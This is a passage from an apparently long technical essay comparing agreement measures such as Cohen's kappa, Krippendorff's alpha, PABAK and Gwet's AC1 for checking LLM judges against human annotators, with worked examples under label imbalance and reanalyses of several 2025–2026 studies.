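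The examples also removed much of the conflict between the measures. With them, all four LLMs had both a higher correlation and a higher advantage probability than Mistral had without examples. A researcher who added four examples before comparing these LLMs would have rejected Mistral by either measure.

The gains in correlation are harder to interpret because they cover all four aspects together. An LLM could increase its correlation just by learning that experts rate Fluency higher than Coherence, without getting any better at telling fluent summaries from clumsy ones. Separate results for each aspect would settle this, but the paper gives them only for prompts without examples.

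### Did Mistral really agree with the experts?

Mistral was the only LLM whose Consistency ratings were as skewed as the experts'. Calderon and colleagues present its result as a strength of their method, which they write "captures this nuance in alignment", unlike Pearson's and Spearman's correlations. They also concede that an LLM that always answered 5 would pass the test, because at least 89% of its comparisons would be ties. They call this a flaw and propose a version of the test that gives more weight to items with rare labels.

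These two statements are hard to reconcile, because Mistral was almost exactly the LLM that the second describes. An LLM that always answered 5 would have an advantage probability of at least 0.89, higher than Mistral's 0.87. A perfect LLM would have 1, which is at most 0.11 more than an LLM can get without reading the summaries.

No human's share of points can exceed 1, so the constant annotator would be at most 0.11 behind any expert. The test allows a gap of 0.2 for experts, so the constant annotator would be certain to pass. With the 0.1 allowance for crowd workers, it might fail.

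Mistral's ratings on the other aspects suggest that its match with the experts on Consistency was a coincidence. It gave 95% of the summaries a 5 for Relevance, while the experts gave a 5 to only 22%. Across all four aspects, it almost never gave a rating lower than 3. It seems to have given high ratings regardless of the aspect, which happened to match the experts' high ratings for Consistency.

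The advantage probability is still accurate. If we pick a summary and an expert at random, there is an 87% chance that Mistral's Consistency rating is at least as close to the other experts' ratings as that expert's rating is. A researcher who wants typical ratings for typical summaries could reasonably care about this. But people usually rate consistency to find summaries that misstate the facts, and GPT-4o's ratings would be far more useful for that.

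Calderon and colleagues also conclude from this case that researchers should test each aspect separately. This prevents a good result on one aspect from hiding a bad one on another. In the pooled data, no LLM beat any of the experts, although five of the six passed on Coherence and three on Relevance. But separate testing also allowed Mistral to pass on Consistency, so it doesn't solve the problem of imbalance.

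### Newer LLMs

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) evaluates eleven more LLMs, most of them newer, on SummEval. All three people who developed the original alt-test also worked on this paper, which proposes a different test. The new test takes three human ratings of each item, replaces one with the LLM's rating, and checks whether agreement among the three falls by more than a set margin. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure related to Cohen's kappa.

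Six of the eleven LLMs passed the original alt-test on SummEval, even with an allowance of 0.1. Only two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, passed the new test, and both had also passed the original. The other four that passed the original were all open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

One of the four, Qwen3-8B, beat all three experts in the original test, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra beat only one. The new test reversed their order. Agreement among three experts was 0.60. It fell to about 0.56 when GPT-5.6 Terra replaced one of them and to about 0.51 when Qwen3-8B did. As in the earlier comparison of GPT-4o and Mistral, the smaller model did better on closeness, and the larger one did better on a measure that gives less credit for common ratings.

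Across all eleven LLMs, however, the two tests broadly agreed. We calculate a tau of about 0.45 between the winning rate and the new test's statistic. This isn't a direct repeat of the 2024 comparison, because it involves neither the advantage probability nor a correlation. The paper also doesn't specify which aspect of SummEval it used, so it may have used Coherence or Relevance, where we wouldn't expect a reversal.

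Omar and colleagues also simulated an LLM that always gives the most common label. It passed the new test in at most 32% of runs, and only when the humans' own agreement was close to zero. On data like SummEval's Consistency ratings, such an LLM would pass the original test even though the experts agree with each other on most summaries.

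## The case for correcting agreement for chance

An annotator that gives every item the same label almost never passes the newer test by Omar and colleagues, largely because the test uses Krippendorff's alpha. Like the better-known Cohen's kappa, alpha measures how far agreement exceeds what two annotators would reach if their labels were unrelated.

### How kappa and alpha work

Kappa is raw agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. Chance agreement is the average raw agreement after shuffling one annotator's labels at random among the items many times. Shuffling preserves how often the annotator uses each label but removes any relationship between the labels and the items. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than shuffled labels would give, and a negative value means worse agreement than that.

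With two labels, chance agreement is the probability that both annotators give the rare label plus the probability that both give the common one, if they label independently. In the example with 100 summaries, the majority vote labels 11% as faulty and the constant annotator labels none:

- Chance agreement is 0.11 × 0 + 0.89 × 1 = 0.89.
- Raw agreement is also 0.89, so kappa is 0.

Shuffling the constant annotator's labels changes nothing, so its kappa is 0 at any prevalence. The discriminating annotator flags 22% of the summaries:

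- Chance agreement is 0.11 × 0.22 + 0.89 × 0.78 = 0.718.
- Raw agreement is 0.85, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.718) / (1 − 0.718), or about 0.47.

Accuracy favours the constant annotator by four points, while kappa clearly favours the discriminating one.

Kappa is closely related to phi, the correlation between two sets of yes/no labels. In terms of the two-by-two table:

kappa = 2(ad − bc) / ((a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d))

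Kappa's numerator contains the same ad − bc as phi's, so the two always have the same sign. Kappa is never further from zero than phi, and they are equal if the annotators use the rare label equally often. The discriminating annotator uses it twice as often as the majority vote does, so its kappa (0.47) is lower than its phi (0.51). Kappa is also more practical here because phi is undefined for the constant annotator.

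Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle more than two annotators, missing labels, and scales on which some disagreements are larger than others. Alpha pools everyone's labels to calculate the expected disagreement, so it also lowers the score of annotators who use the labels at different rates. The majority vote and the constant annotator together give 200 labels, of which 11 are rare. Two labels drawn at random from this pool differ 10.4% of the time, and the majority vote and the constant annotator disagree on 11% of the summaries, so alpha is about −0.05. Alpha is 0.46 for the discriminating annotator.

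### An annotator that ignores the items should score zero

The main argument for reporting kappa or alpha first is that zero clearly means chance-level agreement. A raw agreement of 89% could come from an excellent annotator or from one that never read the summaries. In a large enough sample, a kappa well above zero shows that the annotators are responding to something they both notice in the items. Omar and colleagues justify their choice of alpha in the same way, arguing that if independent annotators agree more than chance would predict, their labels contain a shared signal.

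In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, for example, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small open-weight LLMs (Llama, Olmo and Qwen below) label chatbots' answers to simulated patients' questions about mental health. The LLMs said whether each answer advised the patient to manage the problem at home (Manage), see a doctor (Visit), or get something like a lab test or a specialist referral (Resource). The study had no human labels, so it measured only whether the LLMs agreed with each other. The average kappa was 0.118.

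High raw agreement concealed this only on Resource:

| Pair of LLMs | Manage: raw agreement | Manage: kappa | Resource: raw agreement | Resource: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama and Olmo | 31% | 0.000 | 98% | 0.000 |
| Llama and Qwen | 25% | 0.000 | 96% | 0.000 |
| Olmo and Qwen | 79% | 0.480 | 96% | 0.375 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the LLMs agreed on Resource because they gave nearly every answer a "no", and that they did not agree on which answers should get a "yes".

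The published figures are consistent with Llama giving every answer the same label. If it labeled every answer "no" on Resource, its raw agreement with the other two models implies that Olmo labeled 2.4% of the answers "yes" and Qwen 3.8%. Combining these shares with the raw agreement between Olmo and Qwen gives a kappa of 0.375, the reported value. The same calculation works for Manage if Llama labeled every answer "yes".

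On each question, Llama therefore seems to have given every answer the same label. Its raw agreement was 96% to 98% on one question and 25% to 31% on the other, depending only on which label was common, but its kappa was always zero. Olmo and Qwen agreed to some extent on which answers deserved a "yes" on Resource. About 1.2% of the answers got a "yes" from both, compared with the 0.1% expected if their labels were unrelated.

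### The same annotator at three prevalences

Researchers disagree about whether kappa is suitable for imbalanced labels. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tests LLM judges on chatbot responses to users showing signs of psychosis. It gives expected label imbalance as the reason for using kappa, which it describes as robust to imbalance. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses Gwet's AC1 instead of kappa because its labels are imbalanced.

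Both have a point, because "robust" can mean two things. Kappa is robust in the sense that an annotator can't raise it by always giving the most common label, but not in the sense that the same annotator gets the same score in different samples.

Suppose an annotator has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.82, close to those of the discriminating annotator. At a prevalence of 10%, it flags 0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.18 = 24.4% of the items. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.244 + 0.9 × 0.756 = 0.705, and kappa is (0.82 − 0.705) / (1 − 0.705) = 0.39. The same steps give the other rows:

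| Prevalence | Raw agreement | Share of items flagged | Chance agreement | Kappa | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.64 | 82% |
| 10% | 0.82 | 24% | 0.70 | 0.39 | 34% |
| 1% | 0.82 | 19% | 0.81 | 0.07 | 4% |

The annotator recognizes both kinds of item equally well in all three samples, and its raw agreement stays the same, but its kappa falls from 0.64 to 0.07. When one label dominates, chance agreement rises towards raw agreement, leaving little of the agreement beyond chance that kappa measures. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this problem in 1990. *AdversaBench* (2026), which uses LLM judges to find harmful or incorrect chatbot behaviour, uses their name for it, the "high-agreement, low-κ paradox".

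This makes fixed standards for kappa hard to defend. Many researchers use a scale by Landis and Koch (1977), on which the annotator in the table would have "substantial" agreement with the true labels in the first sample, "fair" agreement in the second and "slight" agreement in the third. Liu and colleagues use 0.60 as a minimum for strong agreement, which this annotator would reach only in the balanced sample.

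### Is the fall in kappa a mistake?

At a prevalence of 1%, only about one in 23 of the annotator's flags is correct, as the last column of the table shows. An editor who relied on them would reread 186 summaries out of every 1,000 to find eight faulty ones. The annotator's skill hasn't changed, but its labels have become much less useful for picking out faulty summaries, and a kappa of 0.07 reflects this better than a raw agreement of 0.82.

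A high kappa is also possible when the rare label is very rare. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* argues that kappa would collapse towards zero if the LLM made any mistakes, but this is too strong. If 10 of 1,000 items are rare and an LLM misses one and wrongly flags none, its kappa is 0.95. Kappa depends on how many mistakes the LLM makes compared with the number of rare items. At a prevalence of 1%, an LLM with a sensitivity of 0.82 would need a specificity of about 99.3% to reach a kappa of 0.64.

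Critics' deeper objection is that kappa overestimates chance agreement. When an annotator carefully reads 100 summaries and finds 89 of them faithful, kappa's baseline is calculated as if the annotator would have used "faithful" just as often without reading them. Kappa therefore counts many matches that result from careful reading as chance.

That would be a serious error if chance agreement were an estimate of how many labels were guesses, but it can also be read as the agreement someone could reach by knowing only how common each label is. Under that reading, agreement on the common label is weak evidence of skill, even when both annotators worked hard. Annotators show that they can tell the items apart only by putting the rare label on the right ones. Kappa measures that ability well within one sample, but it is a poor way to compare annotators tested on samples with different prevalences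 or to decide whether one annotator's skill has changed.

### Negative kappa and wild swings

Kappa can be negative even when two annotators agree on most items. In *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026), an LLM extracted legal issues from Italian tax-court judgments and wrote a summary of each. Two tax-law experts rated the results from 1 to 5. When rating the form of the summaries, they gave identical ratings to 78.6% of 28 items and never differed by more than a point. The weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences more than small ones, was −0.11.

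The reported averages and agreement rates are enough to reconstruct the ratings. The first expert gave four summaries a 4 and the second gave two others a 4. All the remaining ratings were 5s. Chance agreement was therefore 0.806, slightly more than the raw agreement of 0.786. (Weighting makes no difference here because the experts used only two grades.)

If one of the second expert's 4s had gone to a summary that the first expert also gave a 4, kappa would have been 0.26. If both had, it would have been 0.63. Another question asked how satisfactory the extracted outcome was, and both experts gave every item a 5. Their agreement was perfect, but kappa is undefined here because it requires dividing zero by zero. Piccioli and colleagues consider kappa uninformative on its own for ratings like these, and chose Gwet's AC2 as their main measure. It was 0.98 for the form of the summaries.

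Alpha can turn negative in the same way. *Exposía* (2026), a study of academic writing and peer feedback, reports this for criteria on which almost everyone received the same mark. Different groups of raters assessing whether a research problem was relevant rarely gave a 0, and tended to give it to different submissions. The study uses a weighted form of raw agreement as its main measure, and treats a low or negative alpha as a reason to check for problems such as an ambiguous instruction.

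*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a very large collection of labelled web pages, has an appendix about "wild swings" in kappa. Kappa becomes more sensitive to small changes as raw agreement and chance agreement approach one. If chance agreement stays the same, an extra percentage point of raw agreement raises kappa by 0.01 / (1 − chance agreement), which is 0.02 when chance agreement is 0.50 and 0.14 when it is 0.93. The appendix includes a case in which raw agreement and kappa rank two results in opposite orders, as they do for the constant and discriminating annotators. However, the choice of kappa didn't affect any of the project's decisions once the results were averaged across categories.

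### A sample with few rare items can't show reliability

A defender of kappa can reply that these swings show how little information the samples contain. The two tax-law experts gave only six ratings below 5, which is almost no evidence of whether they would recognize the same badly written summaries. If the second expert had assigned their two 4s at random, there would have been a 73% chance that neither went to a summary the first expert had rated 4. The negative kappa is therefore not evidence that the experts had conflicting standards. The 78.6% agreement isn't good evidence that they had the same standards either, though a coefficient close to 1 could make a reader think the study had established that they did.

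*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert ranking of security risks with a ranking based on real incidents. It reports a weighted kappa of 0.20 from 17 risks, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The paper treats agreement as weak whenever the interval includes zero. A more cautious conclusion is that the data can't distinguish between no agreement beyond chance and moderate agreement.

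The discriminating annotator's kappa of 0.47 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.25 to 0.69, using the usual large-sample formula. With 100 summaries, we can be fairly confident that this annotator does better than the constant annotator, but we can't be confident about how much better.

This reply works well against the complaint about swings, because collecting more rare items would reduce them. It doesn't answer the complaint about prevalence, because the fall from 0.64 to 0.07 in the earlier table involves no sampling error and would be the same with a million items.

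### The gap between agreement and kappa for 21 judges

The largest study to argue for chance correction is *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026). They tested 21 LLM judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments. They recommend reporting kappa or alpha alongside raw agreement and treating the chance-corrected figure as the main result.

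The paper's most striking result comes from MT-Bench, where judges compare two chatbot answers and experts have labelled the better one or called a tie. Raw agreement, which the paper calls exact match, ranged from 0.79 to 0.85, while kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. For every judge, kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points lower than raw agreement.

Some gap was certain in advance. Rearranging the definition of kappa gives:

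raw agreement − kappa = chance agreement × (1 − raw agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The gap between raw and chance-corrected agreement is positive whenever there is any disagreement and any chance agreement, so only its size is informative. Norman and colleagues acknowledge that the gap follows mathematically from the correction.

However, their explanation of the size of the gap between raw agreement and kappa is wrong. They say that MT-Bench's three labels are balanced, which makes chance agreement about one third, and that a raw agreement of 0.80 to 0.85 then corresponds to a kappa near 0.48. But with that chance agreement, a raw agreement of 0.85 would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78, and the gap would be only 7 or 8 points. They also say that balanced labels raise chance agreement. When two annotators use each label at the same rate, balance lowers it,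 because chance agreement is then the sum of the squared label shares, which is lowest when the shares are equal. To get a kappa of 0.48 from a raw agreement of 0.85, chance agreement would have to be 0.71. If the judge and the experts used each label at the same rate, a single label would have to make up about 83% of their judgments.

A more likely explanation is that the two figures cover different items. Norman and colleagues calculate exact match only for comparisons that the experts did not call a tie. They don't say that they also left ties out of kappa, and they describe MT-Bench as having three labels, including "tie". If kappa included the ties and chance agreement was one third, a kappa of 0.48 would mean raw agreement of about 65% on the full set.

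Suppose the experts called 19% of the comparisons a tie and a judge never did. If the judge matched 85% of the experts' other labels, and the judge and the experts each chose the first and second answers equally often, the judge's kappa over all the comparisons would be 0.48. The experts' ties would account for most of the gap.

The results on the other benchmarks are consistent with this, though they don't prove it:

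- **RewardBench** has two labels. Norman and colleagues randomized the order of the answers, so the labels should be roughly balanced and chance agreement should be about 0.50. This predicts an average gap of about 9 points, and the reported average is about 10.
- **JudgeBench** gives stranger results. The published figures imply a chance agreement of 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B but 0.77 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same 350 items. Such a large difference would be surprising if exact match and kappa used the same judgments.

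The case for reporting kappa doesn't depend on this gap, which shouldn't be used as evidence of how much agreement was due to chance. Researchers also shouldn't assume that 85% agreement on another dataset means a kappa of 0.48. If they report both figures, they should calculate them on the same items and publish the full table of labels so that readers can check the results.

### How imbalance affects AltRA-Test

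Omar and colleagues use chance-corrected agreement to decide whether an LLM passes a test, rather than just to describe how well it agrees with people. Unlike the original alt-test, their AltRA-Test doesn't require the same people to label every item. It compares alpha before and after the LLM's label replaces one of three human labels, and repeats this on many random samples of the items. The LLM passes if, in at least 95% of the samples, alpha falls by no more than 10% of the human disagreement, which is one minus the human alpha.

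If the human alpha is 0.60, the allowance is 0.04. Suppose each human gives the rare label to 11% of the items, and we replace one human with a constant annotator. We calculate that alpha would fall by about 0.33, to 0.27, so the constant annotator would fail. It could be within the allowance only if the human alpha was below about 0.13, or below about 0.17 if the rare label was extremely rare. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, which rules out both cases.

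A different problem is that imbalance can push human agreement below this minimum. Suppose all the humans have a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.82 and make their mistakes independently. Their alpha would be 0.41 at a prevalence of 50%, 0.20 at 10% and 0.03 at 1%. At 1%, researchers who followed the recommendation couldn't use the test, even though the humans were just as skilled. Using it anyway would be risky because the allowance grows as human agreement falls. In the paper's simulations, an LLM that gave random labels passed in 62% to 92% of runs when human agreement was below 0.05.

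The test also needs enough items with the rare label to detect a good LLM. Omar and colleagues don't study imbalance separately, but in their simulations with 200 items, LLMs that were more accurate than the humans passed 82% of the time when there were two labels, compared with at least 98% when there were four or more. They attribute this to the higher chance agreement with two labels, which makes a difference in accuracy harder to detect. Good LLMs also passed slightly more often with balanced labels than with skewed ones, though the simulated annotators made different kinds of mistakes in the two cases. The generally recommended 100 or so items may therefore be too few for a yes/no label when only a few percent of items are a yes.

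Correcting for chance doesn't simply make the test stricter. With an allowance of 0.1, AltRA-Test accepted 44 of 94 LLM-dataset pairs and the original alt-test accepted 42, across nine real datasets where both tests could be applied. Their results matched on 68 pairs. On a dataset about irony, AltRA-Test accepted nine LLMs and the original accepted none. The tests differ in more than chance correction, so these results don't isolate its effect.

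Only one of the paper's real datasets, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object, had independent correct answers. In 44 of 45 cases on this dataset, AltRA-Test's verdict matched whether the LLM was at least as accurate as the average human. But the ten kinds are about equally common in the original collection, so this result is little evidence of how the test performs when one label dominates.

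## The case for agreement coefficients less sensitive to imbalance

Researchers who think kappa overestimates chance agreement want to define chance agreement differently. They think a kappa near zero misleads readers when two annotators agree on 95% of the items, by making near-total agreement look like failure. The two alternatives considered here are PABAK and Gwet's AC1.

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives an example in which two raters each classify 125 people as positive or negative. Both call 118 positive and they disagree about the other seven, so they never agree on a negative. Raw agreement is 94.4%, but kappa is −0.02. Gwet considers such a low value hard to justify for raters who should count as highly reliable. For the same ratings, PABAK is 0.89 and AC1 is 0.94.

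### How the two coefficients define chance

**PABAK** stands for prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, and comes from a 1993 paper by Byrt, Bishop and Carlin. "Bias" here means that one annotator uses a label more often than the other. To remove the effects of bias and prevalence, we replace the two agreement cells of the two-by-two table with their average, do the same with the two disagreement cells, and then calculate kappa. For the discriminating annotator, the 9 and 76 agreements become 42.5 each, and the 2 and 13 disagreements become 7.5 each. Both labels are now equally common, so chance agreement is always 0.5:

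PABAK = (raw agreement − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2 × raw agreement − 1

For two labels, PABAK is the same as two older coefficients, Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S (1954) and Holley and Guilford's G-index (1964). James describes S as rarely used and points out that it doesn't account for imbalanced labels. PABAK has the same limitation, though its name suggests that it adjusts for imbalance.

Byrt and colleagues also showed how imbalance and bias affect kappa. Their prevalence index, P, is (d − a) / n, and their bias index, B, is (b − c) / n:

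kappa = (PABAK − P² + B²) / (1 − P² + B²)

For the discriminating annotator, PABAK is 0.70, P is 0.67 and B is −0.11, which together give the kappa of 0.47 from the previous section. If PABAK and B stay the same, kappa falls as the agreements become more concentrated on one label. Byrt and colleagues recommended reporting measures of prevalence and bias along with kappa.

**AC1** starts from a model of how annotators work:

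1. Gwet assumes that annotators know the correct label for some items and toss a coin for the rest. Agreement counts as chance only if at least one of them tossed a coin.
2. When at least one annotator tosses a coin, they agree half the time.
3. Nobody knows how often this happens, so Gwet estimates it from the labels. Coin tosses produce both labels equally often, so very uneven labels suggest few tosses. If q is the rare label's share of all the labels the two annotators gave, the estimate is 4q(1 − q). This is 1 when q is 0.5, and 0 when nobody uses the rare label.
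4. Chance agreement is half of this estimate, or 2q(1 − q).

AC1 = (raw agreement − 2q(1 − q)) / (1 − 2q(1 − q))

AC1's estimate of chance agreement can't exceed 0.5. As the rare label becomes rarer, this estimate falls towards zero, while kappa's rises towards one. In Gwet's example, the estimates are 0.05 for AC1 and 0.95 for kappa.

Gwet tested the coefficients on simulated samples of 20 to 100 items, in which one label applied to 95% of items on average. When both raters labeled 5% of the items by coin toss, AC1 was less than 1% below the true reliability on average. The G-index (PABAK) was 4% to 5% below, and kappa was 32% to 39% below.

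Vach and Gerke (2023) argue in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that this result is unsurprising, because the simulation defines true reliability using the same coin-tossing model as AC1. The result shows that AC1 works well if annotators behave as the model assumes, but it doesn't show that annotators behave this way.

### Both coefficients prefer the constant annotator

For the 100 summaries, PABAK and AC1 both favour the annotator that never finds a faulty one:

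| Annotator | Raw agreement | PABAK | AC1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Discriminating | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.47 |

PABAK always gives the same ranking as raw agreement, because for two labels it is raw agreement rescaled so that 50% becomes 0 and 100% becomes 1. The averaging step discards the information that matters to the editor. The constant annotator and the majority vote agree on no faulty summaries, but the averaged table shows them agreeing on 44.5.

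AC1 can favour the constant annotator even more than accuracy does. Suppose a third annotator catches nine of the 11 faulty summaries and wrongly flags eight faithful ones. Its accuracy is 0.90, compared with 0.89 for the constant annotator, but its AC1 is 0.87, compared with 0.88. The third annotator uses the rare label more often, which increases q and therefore chance agreement.

AC1 can be high even when an annotator gives every item the common label without reading it, because AC1 treats uneven labels as a sign of certainty. Its model assumes that every label not chosen at random is correct, and such an annotator appears never to choose at random. LLMs can fail in this way. In the mental health study by Liu and colleagues, Llama seems to have answered "no" every time it was asked whether a chatbot recommended a specialist or a lab test. We calculate that its AC1 with Olmo on that question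 would be about 0.98.

Vach and Gerke also point out that 2q(1 − q) is the share of items on which two annotators would disagree if they labelled independently and each used the rare label at the rate q. AC1 therefore compares actual agreement with expected disagreement. If two annotators each give the rare label to 10% of the items independently, they agree on 82% of them, and their AC1 is 0.78 and their kappa 0. If they never give it to the same item, they agree on 80%, the lowest possible share at that rate, and their AC1 is still 0.76, while their kappa is −0.11.

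On Landis and Koch's scale for kappa, 0.76 counts as "substantial" agreement. Vach and Gerke therefore object to using that scale for AC1. Many researchers have done so since *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) compared the two coefficients on psychiatric diagnoses of 67 patients. The review *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also warns against it.

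### Less sensitive to prevalence, but not always stable

The previous section followed an annotator with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.82 through three samples. These are its scores on the other coefficients:

| Prevalence | Raw agreement | PABAK | AC1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| 1% | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.07 |

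This is the best argument for PABAK and AC1. The annotator's skill doesn't change, and neither does its PABAK. PABAK would change if sensitivity and specificity differed, because raw agreement would then depend on prevalence. AC1 changes much less than kappa, which is consistent with James's description of AC1 as having low sensitivity to imbalance. But AC1 moves in the opposite direction from kappa, rising as the annotator's flags become less reliable.

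AC1's dependence on prevalence matters when researchers compare groups of items with different shares of each label. Mohtadi and Demartini (2026), in *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, looked for the kinds of search query on which LLMs and people disagree. They used a language model to turn each query-document pair into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They grouped similar vectors into clusters and measured how well the labels from four LLMs matched the human labels in each cluster. One of their datasets, DL-2019, has 9,260 pairs, of which human assessors judged 27% relevant.

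Some clusters were much more imbalanced than the dataset as a whole. In an example using GPT-4o's labels, kappa fell towards zero in these clusters while AC1 still varied between them, so Mohtadi and Demartini chose AC1. If a cluster contains hardly any relevant documents, AC1 mostly reflects how often GPT-4o wrongly calls a document relevant. That error rate is useful to know, but a high AC1 in such a cluster isn't evidence that GPT-4o would recognize a relevant document.

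They also flag a query as prone to bias if its AC1 varies widely between clusters. The mix of labels alone could cause part of that variation, since the annotator in the table scores from 0.64 to 0.78 without labelling any better or worse.

### What a high PABAK can hide

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in records of AI agents carrying out scientific tasks. It labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence and so on, and labelled the links between steps. Three experts reviewed its labels on 25 records and accepted almost all of them. Pairs of experts gave the same verdict 92.6% of the time. Their average PABAK was 0.853, but their average kappa was 0.067. Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the low kappa to imbalance and say PABAK confirms that disagreements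 were rare.

Disagreements were indeed rare, but so were rejections. We can use the published figures to reconstruct how many of the labels for steps each expert rejected:

| Experts | Labels both reviewed | Rejected by each | Rejected by both | PABAK | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 542 | 39 and 4 | 0 | 0.84 | −0.01 |
| First and third | 416 | 26 and 3 | 3 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
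| Second and third | 415 | 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.98 | −0.01 |

PABAK is highest for the second and third experts, who never rejected the same label. Kappa is highest for the first and third, because the first expert rejected all three labels that the third did. The numbers are small, but the kappas are low because the experts mostly didn't agree on which of the LLM's labels were wrong.

The same study reports 95.7% agreement between the experts and the LLM, higher than the 92.6% between experts, and concludes that the LLM performs within the range of human experts. But the 95.7% is the share of the LLM's own labels that the experts accepted, so the LLM is effectively a constant annotator that calls all its labels correct. If two experts each reject a different 4% of the labels, they agree with each other on 92% and with the LLM on 96%. The LLM's higher figure therefore comes mostly from the way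 agreement is calculated. It shows that the experts rejected few labels, but not that they would have chosen the same labels themselves.

### Reporting several measures together

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, report both raw agreement and Krippendorff's alpha, and count an LLM judge as reliable only if both are high. Six judges answered six yes/no questions about each of a chatbot's responses, such as whether it was safe and whether it was a refusal. The researchers translated each response from English into five other languages and checked whether each judge gave the same answers in every language. They also calculated kappa for each pair of judges. The study used no human labels.

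One set of 300 responses, mostly about advice in regulated fields such as finance, contained almost no refusals. Two LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Cohere's Command-A, were almost equally consistent across languages about which responses were refusals, with raw agreement of 99.88% and 99.89%. PABAK and AC1 would both be close to 1 for either judge, but alpha was 0.86 for Gemini and 0.00 for Command-A.

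This difference comes from very few answers. Command-A's figures match a single "yes" among 1,800 answers. Gemini's match seven, six of them for the same response, one in each language, and the seventh for a different response in a single language. Gemini's high alpha therefore depends on one response that it labeled a refusal in all six languages. The two measures together show a difference that raw agreement hides, but readers would need the counts to see how little evidence supports it.

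### Consistency is a different goal from detection

Defenders of PABAK and AC1 can reply that these coefficients measure consistency, and that finding rare items is a separate task with its own measures, such as sensitivity.

This reply works well when researchers expect nearly all items to have the same label and want to confirm it. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested whether LLM judges favour answers that contain citations. They needed pairs of equally correct answers, so they had two people check 200 pairs, and both called 183 of them equivalent. Raw agreement was 92.0%, PABAK was 0.840 and AC1 was 0.918. Zhao and colleagues left out kappa because they had made their validation sets imbalanced on purpose. That was reasonable, since they mainly needed to know that most pairs were as intended, which the count of 183 out of 200 shows more directly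 than any coefficient.

The coefficients would be much less helpful for removing the unsuitable pairs. The two people gave the same label to 184 of the 200 pairs, a raw agreement of 92.0%, and they called 183 of those equivalent. At least one of them chose a label other than equivalent for 17 pairs, and they agreed on only one of those 17.

In another validation set, one answer in each of 100 pairs had more complete supporting evidence. Both people preferred that answer in 91 pairs and called the other nine ties. They agreed on every pair, so kappa would be 1 despite the imbalance.

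If consistency is all that matters, PABAK still adds nothing to raw agreement, which is easier to understand. AC1 does add something, but only by giving a higher score for the same raw agreement when the rare label is used less often.

### Agreement on each label separately

Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed a partial remedy in 1990, which is to calculate agreement separately for each label:

- Rare-label agreement is 2a / (2a + b + c).
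- Common-label agreement is 2d / (2d + b + c).

Rare-label agreement is the probability that, if we pick at random one of the rare labels either annotator gave, the other annotator gave that item the same label. Unlike sensitivity, it doesn't assume that either annotator is correct.

| Annotators | Raw agreement | AC1 | Rare-label agreement | Common-label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote and constant annotator | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.94 |
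| Majority vote and discriminating annotator | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| The two raters in Gwet's example | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.97 |
| First and third experts, Ríos-García and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.97 |
| Second and third experts, Ríos-García and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |

The third and fourth rows have almost the same raw agreement, AC1 and common-label agreement, and only rare-label agreement separates them.

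However, rare-label agreement depends on prevalence about as much as kappa does. For the annotator with sensitivity and specificity of 0.82, it falls from 0.82 to 0.48, then to 0.08 across the three samples. It also has no fixed chance level. If two annotators label independently and both use the rare label at rate q, their expected rare-label agreement is q, so a score of 0.50 is no better than chance in a balanced sample but far better than chance when the label is rare.

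AC1 also can't make up for a lack of rare items. The raters in Gwet's example used the negative label only seven times between them, so their rare-label agreement of zero is weak evidence that they disagree about what counts as negative. Their AC1 of 0.94 isn't evidence of agreement on that question either.

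## The case for scoring each label class separately

Rare-label agreement depends on prevalence because its formula combines both rows of the two-by-two table. Sensitivity and specificity avoid this because each uses only one row. Collot and colleagues, who work at Meta, argue that researchers should choose an LLM judge by the average of the two, which is called balanced accuracy. Youden's J contains the same information on a different scale:

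balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

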